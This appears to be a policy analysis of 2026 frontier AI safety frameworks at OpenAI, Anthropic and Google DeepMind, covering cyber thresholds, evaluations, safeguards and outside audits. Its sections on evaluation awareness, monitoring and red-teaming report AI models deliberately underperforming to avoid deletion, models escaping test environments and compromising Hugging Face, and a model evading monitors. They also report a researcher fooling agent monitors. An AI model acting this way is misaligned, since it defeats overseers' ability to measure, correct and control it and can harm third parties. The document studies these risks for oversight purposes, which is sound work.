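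The difference also affects what two companies do with identical results. Suppose experts at both put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 30%. A company that adds extra safeguards unless it is 95% sure the model is safe will add them, while one that adds them only when a crossing is more likely than not will release the model without them. The second company also has less reason to run a decisive study, because it would have to add safeguards only if the study finds evidence of a crossing.

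OpenAI reached both findings about Astra within a month. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level, and it then gathered more evidence. Its staff were concerned that ExploitBench's answers might have been in Astra's training data, so they built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led tests, it discovered new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

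On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It gave no cut-off score in its announcement and based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. The evidence is strong but doesn't match the written definition exactly. The first of the two ways to meet the definition requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert-led tests in the announcement covered two systems. Another company could have required exploits in more systems and stayed at "cannot rule out", or reached the same conclusion sooner based on the August results.

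### The Last Ones, a simulated company network

Most benchmarks test one skill at a time, but a real cyberattack requires many steps in sequence. To test whether a model can carry out such a sequence, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

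Folkerts and colleagues (2026) described the simulation and tested several models on it. The table shows the results that Anterola and colleagues compiled from that paper and other sources. It also includes AISI's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
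| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | – | 6 of 10 |

Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on whether the developer counts the average number of steps completed or requires a full completion. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average but never finished the attack. A company with a cut-off of 16 steps would have flagged it in February, while a company that required a full completion would not have flagged a model until the April releases. Anterola and colleagues use full completion as the lowest trigger in their proposal for a common minimum threshold.

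With so few runs, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Anterola and colleagues put the success rates of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex below 5%, but ten failures can't establish that. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, an evaluator would need 59 runs without a success. Mythos Preview's two scores, three in ten and six in ten, are also compatible with the same underlying rate. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* attributes the higher score to a later version of the model, but chance could explain some or all of the improvement.

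Results also depend on the token budget, which is the number of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that a model may read and write during an attempt. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same amount, so a model that completes 10 steps with 10 million tokens might complete 16 with 100 million and 22 with a billion. Two developers with the same cut-off of 20 steps could therefore disagree about this model if one tested it with 100 million tokens and the other with a billion.

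The published counts don't always show how many tokens each run was allowed. GPT-4o had only 10 million tokens per run. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times up to 10 million tokens, but only five times up to 100 million. The "0 of 15" in the table therefore includes five attempts at the full 100 million, and a model with a 45% chance of success per attempt would fail all five about one time in 20.

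The simulation was also easier than many real targets. AISI included no active defenders or defensive software and didn't penalise actions that would have set off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Newer models on a harder network

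AISI then built harder simulations, and by December 2026 OpenAI's newest models had solved the hardest of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that simulation as a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High rather than Critical, failed every time.

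A few runs can show that a model has an ability, but showing that it lacks one takes far more. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of an ability, because a model that succeeded 78% of the time would do this only about one time in 20. Ten failures are much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. The count for GPT-6 Astra is slightly harder to interpret because it leaves out unfinished runs. Leaving out runs that stopped because of a technical fault is harmless, but leaving out runs in which the model got stuck would raise the measured success rate.

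GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. At that price, an attacker could make 100 attempts for less than $17,000. A developer that tests a model ten times on a fixed budget may spend less than a criminal group would, so its test could miss attacks the group could afford.

AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, but the test conditions leave room for disagreement. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is right for measuring ability but not for predicting what ordinary users can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the network. OpenAI's definition requires "hardened targets" but doesn't mention active defenders. A company that considered human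 monitoring part of a hardened target could accept all of AISI's results and still decline to say that the models had crossed the threshold.

The new simulation will also be of limited use for the next generation of models. It distinguishes GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but a stronger model can't score higher than 12 out of 12. To compare stronger models, AISI would have to measure speed or cost, or build another network with active defenders.

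### Models that recognise a test

A low score helps rule out that a model has crossed a threshold only if the model was trying to do well. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and might then hide what they can do. More generally, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests of models. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

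Evaluators can't measure a model's awareness of being tested just by counting how often the model mentions it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling.

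There is less evidence that models deliberately underperform. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research from December 2025, reports that models could do so when prompted but that AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. IAPS describes a case in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. One case doesn't show how common this is in ordinary evaluations, but even a small chance of it weakens a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold.

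A model's awareness of testing weakens the claim that it is safe much more than the claim that it has crossed a threshold. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and its test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If the model scores low, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 10%. But if one in five dangerous models would recognize the test and hide the ability, the same low score leaves a 24% chance of danger. The chance of danger after a high score changes only from 90% to 88%.

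Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness. If that is right, findings that a model has not crossed a threshold will become less reliable as models approach the thresholds. Two companies whose models get the same low score might then reach different conclusions because only one looked for signs of hidden ability.

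Models can also raise their scores by cheating. In one AISI cyber test that a configuration error had made impossible, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI treats the number of cheating attempts it detects as a lower bound because its monitoring may miss others. Evaluators therefore need to check how a model reached its answer, even when a high score seems to show that it has crossed a threshold.

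### What evaluators would need to report

Government institutes have started to test models jointly, which removes some of these differences in method. In July 2026, the UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench and shows 95% confidence intervals, so readers can see which gaps might be due to chance. But ExploitBench gives each model a known flaw to exploit, so it doesn't measure how well a model finds new flaws, an ability central to OpenAI's Critical threshold.

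Even a single institute's older and newer results may not be comparable, because its methods change over time. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI had given the agents that access because an attacker would have it too. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs its tests. These changes make testing safer, but a model that can't freely look things up may score lower than an equally capable model did before.

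Researchers have proposed standards that would make such differences visible. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the token budget, the test software and the number of runs in advance, and to report a range rather than a single success rate. They also adopt three criteria from earlier work on risk modelling for choosing a test: models must not have saturated it, independent researchers must have replicated it, and it must be directly relevant to the risk. They judged that "The Last Ones" met the first and third criteria in July 2026 but lacked independent replication. McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, in 2025. It covers how evaluators built and graded a test, how they elicited the model's abilities and how people performed on the same tasks.

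Such reports would show readers why two companies had reached different verdicts, but wouldn't always let anyone repeat the test. Publishing biology questions and model answers could help the people the threshold is meant to stop, and would let later models learn the answers in training. Bio-Probe relies on unpublished experimental results, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, but outsiders can't rerun the test without OpenAI's cooperation.

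## What safeguards follow when a threshold is crossed

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may not release a High model without safeguards, and must halt development of a Critical one until it has specified stronger protections. Anthropic promises particular protections against weapons misuse, but will commit to delaying a model only under certain competitive conditions. At both companies, executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. We can therefore infer from a crossed threshold that a company must provide some protection, but not how much. A company can also heavily protect a model that has crossed no threshold, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

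### What the frameworks require

| Threshold | Before release | Development and internal use | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI (High) | Safeguards against misuse | None listed | A list of High security practices |
| Cyberattacks, OpenAI (High) | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | The same list |
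| Research automation, OpenAI (High) | Only the general rule for High models | None listed | The same list |
| All three categories, OpenAI (Critical) | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, then safeguards throughout development | A Critical standard, which the framework leaves blank |
| Known weapons, Anthropic | Classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties | None listed | "A number of noteworthy security controls" |
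| Novel weapons, Anthropic | Protections at least as strong, covering more kinds of use | None listed | At least as strong as for known weapons |
| Research automation, Anthropic | Internal red-teaming that finds more than its bug-bounty participants do | Logs of all critical AI development, analysed by AI; alignment assessments | Ambitious research projects on security |

These entries are not equally binding. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For novel weapons, it recommends much more protection than it promises to provide. It plans to extend its current protections, known as ASL-3, to more kinds of requests. Its recommendation for the industry is protection strong enough that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal a model or reliably get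 around its safeguards. That would probably mean the fourth of five security levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND.

Some of Anthropic's plans are also less binding than they sound. Anthropic says in its policy that it "will" complete the security research and logging in the table's last row. But the table of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere, including in a Frontier Safety Roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments". Anthropic may also change the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report, as long as it tracks and reports the change. Earlier versions of the policy went further, committing the company to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

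Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework makes general release depend on a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. One of the company's own governance bodies must find that argument adequate. The framework also recommends a level of security for model weights at each threshold.

### How much is "sufficiently minimize"?

OpenAI's central phrase doesn't specify a level of risk, but the framework gives staff a procedure for applying it. They list the ways a severe harm could come about, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what score it must reach. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards together are enough. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the group or decide without it. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

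OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes this version as setting stronger requirements for what sufficiently minimising the risk means in practice. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague", because sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability. The criticism is fair to the published text, which gives only illustrative examples of safeguards and tests, and no required scores. One team could require a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests and another could require 99%, and both could have followed the procedure correctly. Out of 1,000 such requests, 100 would get past the first filter and 10 past the second.

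OpenAI's own results show how broadly the phrase can be interpreted. The company treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in biology and released it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its external filters, refused only 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). GPT-6 Astra, which was also below the Critical level in biology, refused 97.3%. The comparison exaggerates the difference in ordinary use, because attacker models wrote these prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI's filters would have stopped some of the answers. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for both models, despite the large gap in refusals on these prompts.

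The security requirements have a similar weakness. OpenAI lists practices it will require for High models, including multi-factor authentication, encryption, isolated networks, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It does not say what kind of attacker these practices must keep out. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch argued that nobody can judge the level of security from principles like these. Anthropic's RAND benchmark is more informative because it describes the attacker, but Anthropic only recommends it. Neither company has firmly committed to stopping a particular class of attacker, so outsiders have no such commitment to check it against.

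### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cyber capability. OpenAI therefore had to apply its High security practices, put safeguards against misuse in place before release, and guard against misaligned behaviour before using the model widely internally. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did at least as well on AISI's simulated corporate network that month, but it crossed no cyber threshold because Anthropic didn't have one.

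Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview, but left it free to hold back models in cases the policy doesn't cover. Anthropic did not offer the model to the general public, but gave selected organisations access for defensive security work through Project Glasswing. Limited early access later became common at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both companies as releasing some models to selected partners first.

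Protections that a company adopts for one danger can also help against another. Security that Anthropic adopts because of biological weapons also makes it harder to steal a model to use for hacking, since a thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities. Its weapons classifiers are more specific, so one that recognises questions about pathogens won't necessarily stop someone who wants help hacking into a bank.

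Restricting access can reduce misuse more than safeguards on a public product do. Suppose 1,000 members of the public want to use a model for serious cyberattacks, and its safeguards stop 95% of them. Fifty still get help. Another company has no capability threshold and no cyber filters, but it gives an equally capable model only to 50 vetted organisations. If criminals take over accounts at two of them, only two attackers get help.

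Anthropic had not committed to keeping such limits in place. OpenAI would have violated its framework if it had released GPT-5.5 without cyber safeguards, whereas Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone the next day without breaking any cyber-specific promise in its main safety policy. Customers and governments could see that access was limited, but they could not learn from the policy what conditions had to be met before Anthropic widened it.

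### How OpenAI handled Astra before release

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level, and so the first to which its strictest rule applied.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| After a security incident in July | Pauses some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's |
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out the Critical cyber level, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter controls |
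| 18 August | Discloses the two-week pause and keeps its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases the model as GPT-6 Astra, with advanced cyber functions restricted |

The two-week pause is weaker evidence that thresholds are effective than it first appears. In July, other OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its account of 1 September, OpenAI said the pause came after that incident and was meant to strengthen the training infrastructure. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never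 before paused aspects of development over safety, and quoted OpenAI as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The incident and the growing concern about Astra probably both contributed, so the pause doesn't show what a threshold would have achieved alone.

OpenAI's actions on 7 August are more clearly connected to the threshold. The company encrypted Astra's weights and restricted access to them, isolated its test environments, and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Work that did not meet these conditions had to stop. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that "a significant number" of workloads were still paused, and that it was moving safety research to the new environments first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had also voluntarily told the White House that it planned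 to delay the release.

However, OpenAI did not stop all development of Astra. Its framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but it released Astra under the existing version.

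A strict reader could conclude that OpenAI never publicly met the condition for resuming development. OpenAI can answer that the framework requires it to specify a standard, not to publish one, and that it specified one in practice through its August controls. It can also point out that until 1 September it had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and that it considered the safeguards ready by the time it made the formal finding. On that reading, the duty to halt never took full effect, because OpenAI announced the finding and the remedy on the same day.

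The second reading fits the words, but it makes the rule much less useful as a check on the company. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. Outsiders had no written Critical standard for judging that decision. OpenAI tightened controls while the evidence was still uncertain, which was earlier than a narrow reading of its rule required. But it also decided what would count as enough while preparing the model for release.

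### What the monitoring costs and how fast it works

OpenAI's new monitoring uses small detectors that read a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this monitoring covers only training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, as well as work with Astra. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing power a model uses to produce outputs) for that work.

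The figure gives outsiders a rare measure of what a safeguard costs, but not of how well it works. In August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the system flagged a problem. In OpenAI's tests, Astra needed up to 12 hours to build a working attack on a hardened operating system, so a pause within an hour might interrupt such an attempt. It would come too late to stop a model from deleting files or sending out a password.

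By November OpenAI had added faster controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, not counting the time they need to notice a problem and decide to act.

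OpenAI also wants to require evidence of safety earlier. In September, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, so this was not yet a firm requirement of its framework.

### The safeguards on the released model

To release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against misuse and against harmful actions the model might take by itself. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers that can block answers, and reviewed accounts that showed signs of misuse. The main published evidence on refusals comes from a set of cyber jailbreaks, of which Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

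Neither figure is an estimate of how often an attack on the public product would work. OpenAI tested the models without their production filters, which would stop some of the remaining attacks. But a real attacker can keep trying. If each jailbreak independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten different ones would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. The prompts were also designed to defeat earlier models, which makes Astra's improvement look larger. A related concern is that Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

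Tests of the full set of safeguards were also encouraging. Four private red-teaming organisations, which could see where in the system OpenAI had blocked their requests, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks, and the company added protections against them. These results support the claim that successful attacks had become harder, but they cannot show that no jailbreaks remained.

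OpenAI restricted Astra's most useful hacking functions to vetted users, starting with a small group of testers and planning to expand access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a software flaw is usable, with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The added capability lets defenders confirm which flaws are dangerous, but much of the protection depends on OpenAI's vetting and on users keeping their accounts secure. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on additional account security.

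The safeguards against the model's own actions had a different problem, because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important facts about the launch. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to. In one comparison, it followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. This better behaviour lowers the risk, but if Astra does misbehave, the monitors may be less likely to catch it.

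OpenAI also did not apply its misalignment monitoring to one of the interfaces through which developers use Astra, because that interface does not let the model reason and use tools at the same time. On another interface, the monitoring system could check some requests but could not link them or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI disclosed these limits and still found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Another company could have accepted the same evidence but waited until it had closed the gaps.

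### Did equal capability lead to equal safeguards?

By late 2026, two developers with models as capable as Astra would still have had different obligations. Anthropic's July policy, which has no cyber threshold, would have required neither a pause nor a particular safeguard. Axios reported in August that Anthropic considered its guardrails enough to prevent the misaligned behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. This is the company's own assessment, which may be correct, and it concerns a model's own behaviour more than criminal misuse.

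Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold depends on expected harm, so the company could have placed such a model below it. OpenAI would have had to treat the same model as Critical. As Anterola and colleagues note, Google DeepMind has written that its framework would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

Models with the same classification at one company can have different levels of protection. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with the same set of safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. It treated both new models as High in cyber capability, the same classification as GPT-5.6 Sol. On the cyber jailbreak test, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of requests and GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

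Comparing companies would require running the same attacks on their finished products, separately for ordinary and vetted users. Refusal rates from different companies' private prompt sets can't be compared, since one set may be easier than another. OpenAI wrote in September that it was working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks. Such a system could show whether two companies' filters resist attack equally well, but evaluators would need other tests for weight security and the monitoring of internal use.

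## What outside auditors can verify

Developers keep most of the evidence about their tests, security and internal decisions private. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the developer examines that evidence and publishes a conclusion. The usefulness of that conclusion depends on which question the auditor asked.

| Question | Evidence an auditor needs | Access | Can the answer be compared across companies? |
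|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its own framework? | Internal reports, test dates, records of decisions | Documents and private interviews with staff | No, because each company wrote its own rules |
| Has the model crossed the threshold? | Full test results and methods, data on internal use | The model without its safeguards, with its reasoning visible | Only if the auditor applies one definition and one test to every model |
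| Do the safeguards work as claimed? | Results of attacks, logs, records of past failures | The finished product and the internal monitoring systems | Only if the auditor tries the same attacks on each product |

A company can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, it might follow its own procedures perfectly but wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold, and so release it without filters that would have worked.

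### Passing an audit against a weak framework

Suppose two companies each sell a model as capable as Heron. One promises filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests, but they stop 98%. The other promises "appropriate" filters, and they stop 60%. An auditor who checks only whether the companies kept their promises must fail the first and could pass the second, even though the second company's filters would let through 20 times as many of the same dangerous requests.

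*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risk.

Many frameworks are too vague even for a compliance review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), the full report of SaferAI's survey, found a median score of 18% across twelve companies. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and a company can hardly violate a commitment worded that way. The survey scored the companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, so a company with a low score may still act carefully,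 but an auditor would have little to check it against.

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows what a compliance review could add. The company never published the Critical standard that its framework required it to specify. An auditor with access to internal documents could find out whether OpenAI had written one before it restarted its large training run. To judge whether the standard was strict enough, the auditor would also need criteria from outside the company.

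Compliance reviews can still make companies safer. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers.

### When Anthropic's policy requires an outside review

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside check. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a third party reviews once a year whether Anthropic has complied with its main procedural commitments. Version 3.0 also requires an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers its redactions significant. That reviewer assesses, among other things, whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions.

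A model counts as highly capable if it could take over the work of large, leading research teams, or speed it up dramatically, in fields where rapid advances could endanger international security or upset the global balance of power. A model that only helped novices make a known pathogen could cross Anthropic's lower weapons threshold without triggering an external review, no matter how much of the report Anthropic redacted. Anthropic itself decides whether each condition applies. In February 2026, it wrote that its current models did not yet require external review, but that it was already running pilots.

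Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, can also request a review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the trust had not requested one for the August report and recommended that it do so next time. METR's reviews have therefore depended mostly on Anthropic's willingness to open its records.

### METR's reviews of the 2026 Risk Reports

METR has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports that Anthropic published in 2026. In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or its less capable models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found the evidence for it inadequate.

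Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from the report alone, but agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

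Readers learned that the model was probably safe, but also that Anthropic's method couldn't have shown it. A simple pass would have hidden the flaw in the method. If Anthropic had used the same survey for a more dangerous model, it might have reached the same reassuring answer.

METR disagreed more directly with the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than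 two".

Anthropic's research threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a broader study on the same day, using far more internal data. Its sources included figures on training and computing power, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but even with this data it could only narrow the range to roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

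People who read the published evidence still disagreed about what it meant. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, and had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version. The same week, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

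Most readers can't resolve the disagreement themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

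### What a veto does to a published review

Anthropic gave METR very different terms for different pieces of work. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight.

| METR's work with Anthropic | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text |
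|---|---|---|
| Test of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | The model for 10 business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, written answers, an interview with one employee | Review and edit it before METR approved the final version |
| Review of the August report's misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Redact it or block publication |
| Review of the August report's research section, November 2026 | The private report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so |

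Anthropic neither blocked nor redacted the October review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions. But a company's right to block publication makes even the reviews it allows weaker evidence. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three critical ones, the public sees seven favourable reviews and no sign that any are missing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team would receive broader access, similar to an employee's, and publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its conclusions. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company therefore cannot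 suppress an unfavorable conclusion, but it may be able to withhold some of the findings that support it.

### What government institutes add

Government institutes can run the same tests on several companies' models, which company-commissioned reviews rarely do. The UK's AISI did this with its simulated networks and, with its US counterpart, when assessing Kimi K3. Because governments fund these institutes, they also don't depend on developers' fees.

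These tests mainly address whether a model has a dangerous ability. AISI's tests of the Astra models, for example, supported OpenAI's Critical finding but couldn't show whether the cyber safeguards worked, because AISI had switched them off. They also couldn't show whether OpenAI had followed its own procedures. So a government test can confirm a company's most important finding about a model but leave the other two audit questions unanswered.

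### Testing safeguards from the inside

An auditor has to attack safeguards to check them. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and trying to evade the software that monitors AI agents (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

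OpenAI allowed a similar exercise. METR's *Updates* reports that a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal misalignment monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also found new vulnerabilities at Anthropic. The number found at each company is a poor basis for ranking them, because the testers were not all the same, the systems differed, and a company that gives testers more access may look worse because they find more.

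A safeguard can also fail without anyone attacking it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Anthropic then raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". An auditor who had only confirmed that the company had a classifier could easily have missed the gap. Even a thorough annual inspection could miss a gap of that length if it opened just after one visit and closed before the next.

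Comparing safeguards would also require data on who can use each model. A shared cyber threshold would need the same access-control data.

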